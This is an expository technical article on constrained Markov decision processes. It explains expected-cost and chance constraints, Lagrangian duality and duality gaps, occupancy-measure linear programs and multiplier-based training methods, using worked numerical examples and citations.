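# Chance constraints and Lagrangian duality in constrained Markov decision processes

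## Limiting a cost on average or with high probability

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step under uncertainty, collecting reward and accumulating a cost that has to stay within a limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) lists electric grids, networking, robotics and finance among the applications.

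A constraint can limit either the average cost over many runs or the probability that the cost of a single run reaches a budget. With a limit on the average, a linear program solves the problem, and a penalty with the right weight can replace the limit without loss of reward. A limit on the probability is often closer to what a safety engineer wants, but it can lack both of these properties.

### The model and the two constraints

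A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. In state s the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state whose distribution depends only on s and a. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is the trajectory. A constrained MDP also assigns a cost c(s, a) to each step. Over an episode, the rewards sum to the total reward R and the costs sum to the cumulative cost C. Both R and C are random because the transitions are random and the policy may be too.

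Many authors discount the reward and cost of step t by multiplying them by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) do not discount in their chance-constrained problem, arguing that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process*, plan for a drone that must visit a list of sites on a battery that may be too small for the whole tour. A ground vehicle with its own route can meet the drone and recharge it. The state records where the vehicles are and how much charge remains. At each site, the drone chooses whether to fly on or meet the ground vehicle, and at which of two speeds. Disturbances make the energy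 used on each leg random. The planner minimizes expected travel time (in a maximizing convention, the reward is minus the time) among policies whose probability of running out of charge stays below a user-set tolerance.

*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives as an application a surveillance drone that has to keep its energy consumption below battery capacity. Suppose the battery holds 100 units and a flight needs 60 or 130 with equal probability. The drone meets a limit that applies only to average consumption, because the average is 95, but its battery runs out on half of its flights.

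In symbols, an expected-cost constraint is

E[C] ≤ d,

where E is the average over episodes under the chosen policy. A chance constraint is

P(C ≥ b) ≤ δ,

where b is the budget and δ the allowed violation probability. An episode that lands exactly on b counts here as a violation, which is the convention of Chow and colleagues. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, count only costs strictly above the budget. With whole-number costs the difference can matter a good deal, so it is worth checking when comparing papers.

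Checking the constraint on expected cost requires knowing only how often, on average, the policy visits each state-action pair. These expected counts, possibly discounted, form the occupancy measure ρ, and E[C] is the sum of ρ(s, a)·c(s, a) over all pairs. This sum is linear in ρ, which is why the problem can be written as a linear program. Checking the chance constraint requires the whole distribution of C, which also depends on how costly steps cluster within an episode, and ρ does not capture this. As Lu and Yi point out, the set of policies that satisfy the chance constraint is in general nonconvex, meaning that a blend of two permitted policies may break the limit.

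### A ten-step example

A small problem with one state and ten steps shows the difference. At each step the agent chooses either a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, or a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1. The total reward R and the total cost C therefore both equal the number of risky actions. The task is to maximize E[R], first subject to E[C] ≤ 1 and then subject to P(C ≥ 1) ≤ 0.1.

Always playing risky earns 10 but breaks both limits, while always playing safe earns nothing and strictly satisfies both. Because costs come in whole units, C ≥ 1 means at least one risky step, so the chance constraint requires at least nine in ten episodes to have no risky steps. The violation probability is the same whether the agent plays risky once or ten times in the remaining episodes. The environment is deterministic, so any randomness in C comes from the policy.

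Control engineers often write this kind of limit in terms of safe states. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stay inside a safe set at every step. If each step outside the set has a cost of 1 and b = 1, the requirement becomes P(C ≥ 1) ≤ δ. This is a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps together, whereas a stage-wise constraint limits the probability of being unsafe at each step separately.

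A chance constraint limits how often episodes fail but not what happens in the failed ones, so an optimal policy may use the permitted failures to lower its average cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using little energy. The standard chance-constrained policy sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. When the researchers optimized only the energy of successful runs, the energy cost of those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulations. Accepting a few failures in exchange for savings may be reasonable for a building that occasionally gets too warm. The paper gives an airline as a counterexample, since the fuel saved by a crashed aircraft should not count as a benefit.

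### Chance constraints over an uncertain model

The name "chance-constrained MDP" also covers a different problem, and a search of the literature returns both. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2025), in *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treat the step costs, and in one version the transition probabilities too, as random variables, because in practice people estimate them from data. Their constraint requires that the *expected* discounted costs stay below their limits with at least a given probability. For a single cost it reads

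P(E[C | model] ≤ d) ≥ p,

with the outer probability taken over which model is the true one.

For the drone, this would be the operator's uncertainty about the battery's typical drain. Measuring the drain exactly would remove that uncertainty and reduce the constraint to E[C] ≤ d. The constraint P(C ≥ b) ≤ δ would remain a chance constraint even if the model were known perfectly, because a gust can still empty the battery on a particular flight. The policies also differ in their use of memory. When only the costs are random, Varagapriya and colleagues can, without loss, consider only policies that depend on the current state, whereas Lu and Yi let their policies depend on the trajectory because the chance constraint does. Here, the constraint is on the cost of the trajectory, and the model is taken as given.

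### From a penalty weight to a multiplier

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error on a reward signal. The usual way to limit a cost c is to multiply it by a weight w, subtract it from the reward r, and train on r − w·c. This method is popular because any standard algorithm then applies unchanged. However, Paternain and colleagues observe that no straightforward relation connects the weight to the trained policy's cost, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

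*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) reports that, in the related task of training a neural network with at least half of its parameters removed, a bisection search for the penalty weight took seven complete training runs. It also objects to such weights in principle. The limit doesn't appear in a weight, so anyone who lowers the weight relaxes the requirement while appearing to tune a setting. For example, a language model that must never give an unsafe response may end up giving a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, without anyone having recorded that trade-off.

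Penalizing only the cost above the limit does not remove the difficulty. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy training, such smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, and large weights can amplify noise in the training gradients and make the policy overcautious.

This tuning works only if some weight yields the intended policy, and whether one does is a question about duality. If none does, a designer can keep searching but will find only policies that break the safety limit or give up more reward than they need to.

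Write V(π) for the expected reward of a policy and g(π) for its constraint violation, meaning E[C] − d for an expected-cost constraint and P(C ≥ b) − δ for a chance constraint. A policy is feasible when g(π) ≤ 0. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ·g(π), with λ ≥ 0,

and λ is the multiplier. For an expected-cost constraint this is the familiar penalty on cost, plus a constant λd that does not affect the choice of policy. For a chance constraint it amounts to a fine of λ on every episode whose cost reaches b, however far it overshoots.

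What turns the penalty into a method is a rule for adjusting the weight. After each round of training one sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η·g(π)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the limit and falls when there is slack. The fixed penalty, as Ramirez and colleagues remark, is the special case η = 0.

### The dual value and the duality gap

For each λ, let D(λ) be the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. Take any feasible policy π and any λ ≥ 0. Since g(π) ≤ 0,

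V(π) ≤ V(π) − λ·g(π) ≤ D(λ).

By weak duality, every D(λ) is an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy. The dual value D* is the lowest of these bounds over all multipliers, so the constrained optimum V* cannot exceed it. The proof does not use convexity, which Sagnol (2019) emphasizes in *Convex Optimization* for minimization problems, where the inequality is reversed. The difference D* − V* is the duality gap, and strong duality means that it is zero. When the gap is positive, no feasible policy earns a reward as high as D*.

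Ramirez and colleagues give a one-variable problem that can be solved by hand. Restated as a maximization with the limit set at 0.6, the problem is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to maximize the reward 1 − cos x while keeping the cost sin x at or below 0.6. The solution is the point where sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8, with reward 0.2. If the limit is instead imposed through a weight w, the penalized reward 1 − cos x − w·sin x is convex on the interval, so its maximum is always at an endpoint. For w below 1 the maximum is at x = π/2, where the cost is 1, above the limit. For w above 1 it is at x = 0, where the reward is zero. At w = 1 the endpoints tie, so no weight gives the correct x. The dual value, attained at w = 1, is 0.6, which leaves a duality gap of 0.4.

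An adjusting multiplier can sometimes do better than any fixed one. Ramirez and colleagues report that, on this problem, the multiplier method found the constrained optimum at every limit they tried, provided they damped the updates heavily enough. This result concerns only how the updates behave on one small problem, and the duality gap is unchanged.

Slater's condition, which appears in nearly every theorem on the subject, requires that some policy satisfy every constraint strictly, g(π) < 0. Boyd and Vandenberghe explain its role in *Convex Optimization* with a picture, adapted here for maximization. Each policy is a point, with its violation g on the horizontal axis and its reward V on the vertical. Each multiplier λ corresponds to a line of slope λ that rests on top of the cloud of points and crosses the vertical axis at height D(λ). If the upper edge of the cloud bulges outward, some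 line touches it at the constrained optimum and the duality gap closes. Slater's condition excludes the case in which the only such line is vertical, which would need an infinite multiplier. If the edge has a dent at the optimum, every line passes above it and a gap remains, whether or not Slater's condition holds.

In the ten-step example, taking the safe action at every step gives E[C] = 0 < 1 and P(C ≥ 1) = 0 < 0.1, so Slater's condition holds for both limits. Any duality gap in either problem must therefore come from the shape of the cloud.

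When the duality gap is zero, the dual problem gives the optimal value but may not determine the policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a hub and two regions. It cannot stay at the hub for two steps running, it must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise it should be at the hub as much as possible. Tossing a fair coin at every choice puts it in each place a third of the time, which is optimal. If the hub gives a reward of 1 per step, the coin-tossing policy maximizes the weighted reward only when each region also has a weight of 1. But at those weights every policy earns the same weighted reward, including one that stays in a single region for ever. So no fixed weights will reliably lead a learner to the required behaviour, even though the problem has no duality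 gap.

### What a policy may remember

The cloud of points depends on which policies are allowed. A memoryless policy chooses its action probabilities using only the current state and possibly the time. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far in the episode. A mixed policy draws one deterministic policy at random before the episode and follows it throughout. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and Lygeros, 2024) contrasts this with the more common practice of randomizing at every step.

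In the ten-step problem, two policies can have the same expected cost but different probabilities of violating the constraint. Suppose a memoryless policy plays risky with probability 1/2 at each step. It plays risky five times on average, and its violation probability, the probability of at least one risky step, is 1 − (1/2)^10, or about 0.999. Suppose a mixed policy instead chooses before the episode, with equal probability, to play risky at all ten steps or at none. It also plays risky five times on average, but its violation probability is 0.5. The two policies have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and expected cost, so any expected-cost constraint either allows both or excludes both.

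A history-dependent policy can reproduce the mixed one by choosing its first action with a coin toss and repeating that action from then on. Mixed policies and randomized history-dependent policies are equivalent in general, and Schmid and colleagues base their 2023 method on this equivalence. Often a policy needs only a small part of the history. For a limit on cumulative cost, it needs the cost accumulated so far, and adding this to the state gives a budget-augmented state. The drone's planner already has such a state, because its state includes the remaining charge.

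Designers sometimes have good reasons to avoid randomization. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, mentions accountability and explainability, since it is hard to defend a system that chooses at random what a customer sees or how a car drives. But with only deterministic memoryless policies, the set of achievable reward and cost pairs may be nonconvex, and Schmid and colleagues warn that strong duality may then fail. Randomizing makes the set convex. In the cosine problem, drawing x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise earns an expected reward of 0.6, exactly the dual value, at an expected cost of 0.6. However, the cost is 1 with probability 0.6, so this is a solution only if the limit applies to the average cost.

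## Solving the expected-cost problem with a linear program or a multiplier

When the limit applies to the average cost and the planner knows the transition probabilities, a linear program finds the best policy. A linear program maximizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves very large ones. Here the variables are the entries of the occupancy measure, which describes how often the planner takes each action in each state. The planner solves for these frequencies first, then works out the policy from them.

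### The linear program

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, an episode starts in state s with probability μ(s), and action a in state s leads to s' with probability p(s' | s, a). With discounting, the occupancy measure of a policy is

ρ(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

and its entries sum to 1/(1 − γ). Many papers multiply ρ by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to 1, which shrinks every expected reward and cost by the same factor.

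An arbitrary table of nonnegative numbers is usually not an occupancy measure, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there. For every state s, the flow equation

Σ_a ρ(s, a) = μ(s) + γ · Σ_{s', a'} p(s | s', a') · ρ(s', a')

must hold. The left side is the discounted number of visits to s, and the right side adds the starts in s to the discounted arrivals. The program is then

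maximize Σ_{s, a} r(s, a) · ρ(s, a)

subject to the flow equation for every state s,

Σ_{s, a} c(s, a) · ρ(s, a) ≤ d,

and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions gives a linear program with 10,000 variables, 1,000 flow equations and one row for each expected-cost constraint. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) cites Theorem 3.3 of Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for the equivalence between this program and the original problem. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* call this program the dual, whereas Altman calls it the primal.

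With a fixed number of steps, we can drop the discount and give ρ a time index. In the ten-step example, the variables reduce to the probabilities x_1, …, x_10 of playing risky at each step. The program maximizes their sum subject to that sum being at most 1, so the optimal reward is 1, and any ten probabilities that add up to 1 achieve it.

To read a policy off a solution, divide each entry by the total for its state:

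π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_{a'} ρ(s, a').

In states where the total is zero, any choice of action works. This policy has ρ as its occupancy measure. Once the action probabilities are fixed, the flow equations become a linear system for the number of visits to each state, and with γ < 1 the only solution is the visits that the policy generates. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the same argument to show that memory doesn't help under an expected-cost constraint. Any policy, even one that uses the full history, has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow equations, and the memoryless policy read off from that measure has the same expected reward and cost.

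The reward and the cost need the same discount factor, since otherwise a single ρ cannot give both expectations. With different factors, optimal policies may have to change over time, as *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) notes. The blog post cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that with many distinct factors, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected.

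The other condition is that total visits stay finite. Dufour and Genadot (2019), in *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes*, warn that without discounting, on an infinite horizon, occupancy measures can be infinite and a solution of the flow equations may not correspond to any policy. For example, suppose there is a state that the agent can never reach but would never leave. With γ = 1, its flow equation is ρ = ρ, which any number satisfies, so the program could count unlimited reward from a state that no episode visits.

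### Why one constraint needs only one randomized state

If this linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. At a corner, the number of positive variables is at most the number of rows, not counting the requirements ρ ≥ 0. There is one flow equation per state, plus one cost row. Unvisited states have no positive variables, and their equations drop out of the count. Every visited state has at least one positive variable, so at most one state can have a second. Some optimal policy is therefore deterministic everywhere except in at most one state, where it chooses at random between two actions. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) prove the general version in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, where K constraints require at most K extra actions.

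A memoryless policy of this kind may still randomize every time it visits that state, with no limit on the number of times. Feinberg and Shwartz also construct optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomizing along any trajectory. Alternatively, the planner can randomize once, before the episode. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, show that with K constraints a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is optimal, and that the policies can be ordered so that consecutive ones differ in only one state. With one constraint, the planner therefore needs at most two deterministic policies, which differ in only one state.

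The weights of the mixture generally differ from the action probabilities. Suppose that in some state the agent can stay or leave for good, with γ = 0.5. Always staying gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits, and always leaving gives 1. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each visit has an occupancy of 2/3 for each action. To match this, a mixed policy must choose "always stay" with probability 1/3 and "always leave" with probability 2/3. Choosing them with equal probability would produce too much staying, and if staying is costly, the mixed policy would exceed the limit.

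The optimal probabilities also depend on where episodes start. In a two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, which *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) also analyses, an agent in the left state can stay, with no reward or cost, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. Starting in the right state gives reward 1 and cost −1. Only the first step counts, and the average cost may not exceed zero. If three-quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right from the left state with probability 1/3, which makes the average cost 3/4 · 1/3 − 1/4 = 0. If two-thirds start on the left, the probability rises to 1/2, and if all of them do, the agent must never move. An unconstrained MDP always has one deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, but with a constraint, a policy that is optimal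 for one mix of starting states can exceed the cost limit on another. A reviewer should therefore ask which mix the designer assumed.

The problem is much harder if policies can't randomize. The blog post proves that deciding whether any deterministic memoryless policy meets a set of expected-value constraints is NP-hard. The proof turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a tour of a network can visit every node exactly once before returning to its start, into a constrained MDP. Nodes become states, links become actions, and each departure from the starting node earns a reward of 1. On a network of N nodes, such a policy earns exactly 1/(1 − γ^N) only if it returns to the start every N steps, which requires touring all the nodes. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can require exactly that value.

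### The multiplier as the price of budget

Every linear program has a dual program, with one variable for each row of the original. Let v(s) be the variable for the flow equation of state s and λ the variable for the cost row. The dual is

minimize Σ_s μ(s) · v(s) + λ · d

subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a) + γ · Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) · v(s') for every pair (s, a),

and λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the smallest v(s) satisfying these inequalities is the most reward an agent starting in s can collect when λ is subtracted for each unit of cost. The objective is therefore D(λ), and its minimum over λ is the dual value D*. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programs have the same optimal value as long as some policy is feasible, so the finite problem has no duality gap, even without Slater's condition. Altman shows in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*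 that, under suitable conditions, there is also no gap between the two programs for total costs.

At the optimum, the multiplier is positive only if the policy uses up the budget. The optimal policy takes only actions for which the inequality above holds with equality, so in the one state where it randomizes, both actions must be equally good after the fine.

The optimal multiplier λ* can also be read as a shadow price on the limit. Let the perturbation function F(d) be the highest expected reward achievable when the limit is d. Where F has a slope, that slope is λ*, so raising the limit slightly increases the reward by about λ* times the change. In the ten-step example, F(d) = d up to d = 10, so λ* is 1 over that range. Suppose instead that a risky action earned 3 in each of the first five steps and 1 in each of the last five, at a cost of 1 every time. The planner would use the first five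 units of the limit on the steps that earn 3, so λ* would be 3 for limits below 5, 1 between 5 and 10, and 0 above 10, where raising the limit adds no reward. Someone negotiating a safety limit can thus use λ* to estimate how much reward would be lost under a slightly stricter one.

Slater's condition gives an upper bound on the optimal multiplier λ*. If some policy π₀ stays below the limit by a margin m, then D(λ) is at least V(π₀) + λ · m for every λ. Since D(λ*) = V*, λ* is at most (V* − V(π₀))/m. In the ten-step example, the always-safe policy has reward 0 and margin 1, which gives λ* ≤ 1, and the true value is 1. A very large multiplier in training therefore suggests that no policy can stay far below the limit, or that the agent has not yet found the policies that satisfy it.

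### Why the duality gap is zero

The absence of a duality gap is more surprising than the linear program can make it look, because most reinforcement learning adjusts the policy directly, and the problem is not convex in the policy. Suppose an agent must choose "forward" in a first state to reach a second, and "forward" again there to earn a reward of 1. Any other choice ends the episode with no reward. A policy that goes forward with probability q in both states has an expected reward of q². Never going forward earns 0 and always going forward earns 1, but the policy halfway between them earns only 1/4, which is less than their average of 1/2.

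Averaging the two occupancy measures works better. The resulting policy goes forward with probability 1/2 in the first state. In the second state it goes forward with probability 1, because the policy that never goes forward never visits that state and so doesn't affect the action probabilities there. The resulting policy earns 1/2, the average of 0 and 1.

Paternain and colleagues build their two-part proof on this fact. Their theorem covers discounted problems with continuous states and actions, where the finite linear program is not available. If the rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, the duality gap is zero.

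The first part shows that the perturbation function F is concave. Take two limits d₁ and d₂, with optimal policies π₁ and π₂ and occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂, and choose a weight α between 0 and 1. The set of occupancy measures is convex. In the finite case this follows from the linearity of the flow equations, and for continuous spaces Paternain and colleagues rely on a 1988 result by Vivek Borkar. So some policy has the occupancy measure αρ₁ + (1 − α)ρ₂. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in ρ, so this policy earns αF(d₁) + (1 − α)F(d₂) at an expected cost of at most αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂. The best policy at that intermediate limit can only do as well or better, and therefore

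F(αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂) ≥ αF(d₁) + (1 − α)F(d₂).

The second part turns concavity into strong duality. A concave function lies on or below a straight line that touches it at d. Let λ* be the slope of that line. It cannot be negative, since a looser limit never lowers the optimum, and Slater's condition keeps it finite by ensuring that slightly stricter limits are still feasible. Any policy π, feasible or not, earns at most F at its own expected cost, so

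V(π) ≤ F(E[C]) ≤ F(d) + λ* · (E[C] − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ F(d) for every policy π, so D(λ*) ≤ V*. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so the duality gap is zero.

This argument depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure ρ, so it holds even though the problem is non-convex in the action probabilities. The proof does not extend to a violation probability, because ρ does not determine that probability.

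### What a restricted class of policies costs

A neural network cannot represent every policy, and the set of occupancy measures it can produce need not be convex. Paternain and colleagues call a class of policies ε-universal if, for every policy π, the class contains one whose action probabilities differ from those of π by at most ε in total, in every state. They show that the occupancy measures of these two policies, scaled to sum to 1, differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). The bound grows with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) because small differences in action choice lead the agent into different states, and these differences build up over time.

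From this they conclude that the dual value over the restricted class lies between V* and

V* − (B₀ + λ_ε · B) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the cost of one step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier after tightening the limit by Bε/(1 − γ). A tight constraint raises λ_ε and makes the bound weaker.

The bound as printed holds for values multiplied by 1 − γ. The proof drops a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when converting occupancy measures back to values, so for ordinary discounted sums the loss can be of order ε/(1 − γ)². For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent earns 1 per step, but one of its two actions permanently ends the reward. The constraint is so loose that the multiplier is zero. An optimal policy earns 10. If every policy in the class takes the harmful action at least 1% of the time, so that ε = 0.02, the best of them earns 1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.99), or about 9.17. The loss of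 0.83 is above the printed bound of 0.2 and below the corrected bound of 2.

The theorem also compares the dual value with the reward of the best *unrestricted* policy. It does not guarantee that the class contains a feasible policy with nearly that reward, or that training will find one. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a network often outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, sometimes with a variance, and that such policies are not universal in the required sense.

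In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter bridge is unsafe, and the agent must avoid it with 99% probability. This constraint fits the expected-cost form as long as the cost counts at most one unsafe crossing per episode. When an exact shortest-path algorithm maximized the Lagrangian at each multiplier update, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly. Merging grid cells, which forced the policy to act the same way across larger areas, widened the gap, and with very coarse cells the agent failed to learn the task.

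### The right multiplier does not select a policy

In the ten-step example with the limit E[C] ≤ 1, the optimal multiplier is 1. Because R and C are always equal there, the Lagrangian at λ = 1 is

E[R] − (E[C] − 1) = 1

for every policy. Playing risky at all ten steps maximizes it, and so does never playing risky, although the first policy costs ten times the limit and the second earns nothing. Below λ = 1 the only maximizer is always risky, and above it always safe. No weight singles out the policies that solve the problem.

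The hub-and-regions problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues has the same defect, and they explain why it should be common. Every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, but a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian may not solve the constrained problem. For any fixed λ, the Lagrangian describes an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained problem can be solved only by randomizing, this deterministic policy maximizes the Lagrangian without solving the constrained problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but only playing all three equally often, at random, is still safe if the opponent adapts.

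A fixed weight is enough in some problems. In the variant with five lucrative steps and a limit of 5, any λ strictly between 1 and 3 makes risky actions worthwhile only in the first five steps. The penalized problem then has a unique solution, whose cost is exactly 5. This works because F has a kink at that limit. For most other limits, F has no kink and the optimal policy has to randomize.

With one constraint and a known model, a simple repair is to find λ* and mix two maximizers, one with cost above the limit d and one with cost below it, so that the average cost equals d. In the ten-step example, the mixture plays risky at every step in 10% of episodes and safe at every step in the rest.

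### Keeping the multiplier running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the multiplier λ during deployment. In training, they add λ to the state and use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train a policy π(a | s, λ) that maximizes the Lagrangian for every value of λ. In deployment, λ starts at zero. After each block of steps, the system updates λ by the usual rule, using the average cost in that block, and the agent then acts on the new λ.

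The guarantee concerns per-step averages over a single infinite run. It assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, that each step's cost differs from the limit by at most B, and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of the average cost. Under these assumptions, the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one, and the expected average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size. A second version of the theorem replaces the assumption of unbiased estimates with long enough blocks and a further condition on the dual function.

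The ten-step problem shows how this works if each episode serves as a block. With η = 0.1 and ties going to the safe action, the agent plays risky throughout the first two episodes, which raises λ to 1.8. Each safe episode then lowers λ by 0.1, so after nine of them it is 0.9, below the switching point. One all-risky episode returns it to 1.8, and the cycle repeats. Because λ carries past overspending forward, the long-run average cost is 1, as required, even though no single episode costs 1.

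On the hub problem, the trained agent likewise switched between always staying in a region and always leaving it, and on average it spent the required third of its time there. In a larger test, an agent had to divide its time among four regions, with minimum shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

The drawback is that this method does not produce a single policy. Stopping at some λ and deploying the policy for that value loses the guarantee, so an evaluator has to test the policy together with its running multiplier. One alternative is to save the policies from many updates and choose among them at random, but for neural networks this can require storing a long sequence of parameter sets.

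### Training methods that settle down

Primal-dual methods, which alternate small improvements to the policy with small changes to the multiplier, have a related difficulty. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran one on the hub problem for 400,000 short rollouts. Late in training, the multiplier crossed its switching value at about rollout 382,000, but the policy did not respond until about rollout 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in between. Convergence theorems for such methods often cover only the average over training, so they guarantee little about the final policy.

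Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object that averaging lets slack in one episode cancel a violation in another. In the ten-episode cycle above, one episode exceeds the limit by 9 and the other nine each stay below it by 1, so the violations sum to zero. If only the excesses count, the total grows by 9 every cycle. Their algorithm keeps this total to roughly the square root of the number of episodes, so serious violations become rare.

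It does so by replacing the linear penalty with the squared one of the augmented Lagrangian,

V(π) − (1/2η) · max(0, λ + η · g(π))².

For the ten-step problem at λ = 1, this expression has its maximum only where E[C] = 1, so the policies no longer all tie. The squared term does not split into a sum over steps, so maximizing the expression is no longer an ordinary MDP. Müller and colleagues solve it through a sequence of ordinary MDPs. They assume that the designer has a strictly feasible policy and knows by how much it satisfies the constraint, which is reasonable for a racing car that can always drive slowly. Their result applies to problems with finitely many states and actions.

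For continuous problems, Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add a term that discourages large multipliers, −(ω/2)λ² for a single constraint. They prove that the final policy, rather than an average, converges to a global optimum. The result allows several constraints, and the rate does not depend on the number of states or actions. The proof assumes that the Lagrangian has a saddle point and that its gradient is small only near a global optimum, up to a fixed error. The added term also biases the solution. In the ten-step example, it moves the solution to E[C] = 1 + ω, slightly over the limit, so ω has to be small.

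Tightening the limit during training can offset such an overshoot. Bai and colleagues train against a slightly stricter limit and prove that the resulting policy does not violate the original limit in expectation. Their method needs on the order of 1/τ² samples to come within τ of the optimal reward, where an earlier method with zero violation needed 1/τ⁵. The comparison is not quite even, because their method requires a simulator that can start from any state and action, and the earlier one does not. The sample count also grows as 1/φ², where φ is the margin in Slater's condition. A lower bound that Bai and colleagues quote for learning with zero violation contains the same factor, so halving φ should quadruple the data required.

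## Testing whether a chance constraint opens a duality gap

A policy's occupancy measure does not determine its violation probability, so the proof that the duality gap is zero for expected-cost constraints does not carry over to a chance constraint. Whether a gap appears depends on which policies the designer allows.

### Equal occupancy, unequal violation

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero by averaging the occupancy measures of two policies to get a new policy. The proof relies on the new policy's expected costs being the average of the original two policies' expected costs. For the same argument to work with a chance constraint, the new policy's probability of violating the limit would have to be the average of the original two probabilities, but the ten-step example shows that it can differ from that average.

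Suppose we average the occupancy measures of two policies, giving weight 0.1 to the one that always plays risky and 0.9 to the one that always plays safe. Under the averaged measure, the agent plays risky with probability 0.1 at each step. A memoryless policy can produce this measure by choosing independently at random at every step, and a mixed policy can produce it by playing risky throughout a random tenth of episodes and safe throughout the rest.

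Both policies have E[R] = E[C] = 1. The memoryless policy avoids risky steps for a whole episode with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.349, so it violates the limit C < 1 in 65.1% of episodes. The mixed policy violates it in 10%, so only the mixed policy is feasible when δ = 0.1. The policies differ only in how the risky steps cluster. Episodes that violate the limit contain about 1.5 risky steps on average under the memoryless policy and ten under the mixed policy.

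A function of ρ cannot equal both 0.651 and 0.1 at the same ρ, so a linear program whose only variables are the entries of ρ cannot express the chance constraint. The zero-gap proof relies on expressing the constraint this way, so it does not apply here, but the gap could still be zero. Showing that a gap exists requires calculating both the constrained optimum and the dual value.

### The gap for memoryless policies

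Suppose the agent plays risky with the same probability p at every step. Its expected reward is 10p and its violation probability is 1 − (1 − p)^10. The constraint requires (1 − p)^10 ≥ 0.9, which means p ≤ 1 − 0.9^0.1 ≈ 0.0105. The best feasible reward is therefore

V* = 10(1 − 0.9^0.1) ≈ 0.105.

Letting the probability change from step to step does not raise the ceiling of 0.105 on the sum of the probabilities. If the probabilities are p_1, …, p_10, the constraint requires the product of the factors 1 − p_t to be at least 0.9. The average of ten nonnegative numbers is at least the tenth root of their product, so the factors average at least 0.9^0.1, and the p_t sum to at most 10(1 − 0.9^0.1) ≈ 0.105.

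The Lagrangian for a constant p is

L(p, λ) = 10p − λ(1 − (1 − p)^10 − 0.1) = 10p + λ(1 − p)^10 − 0.9λ.

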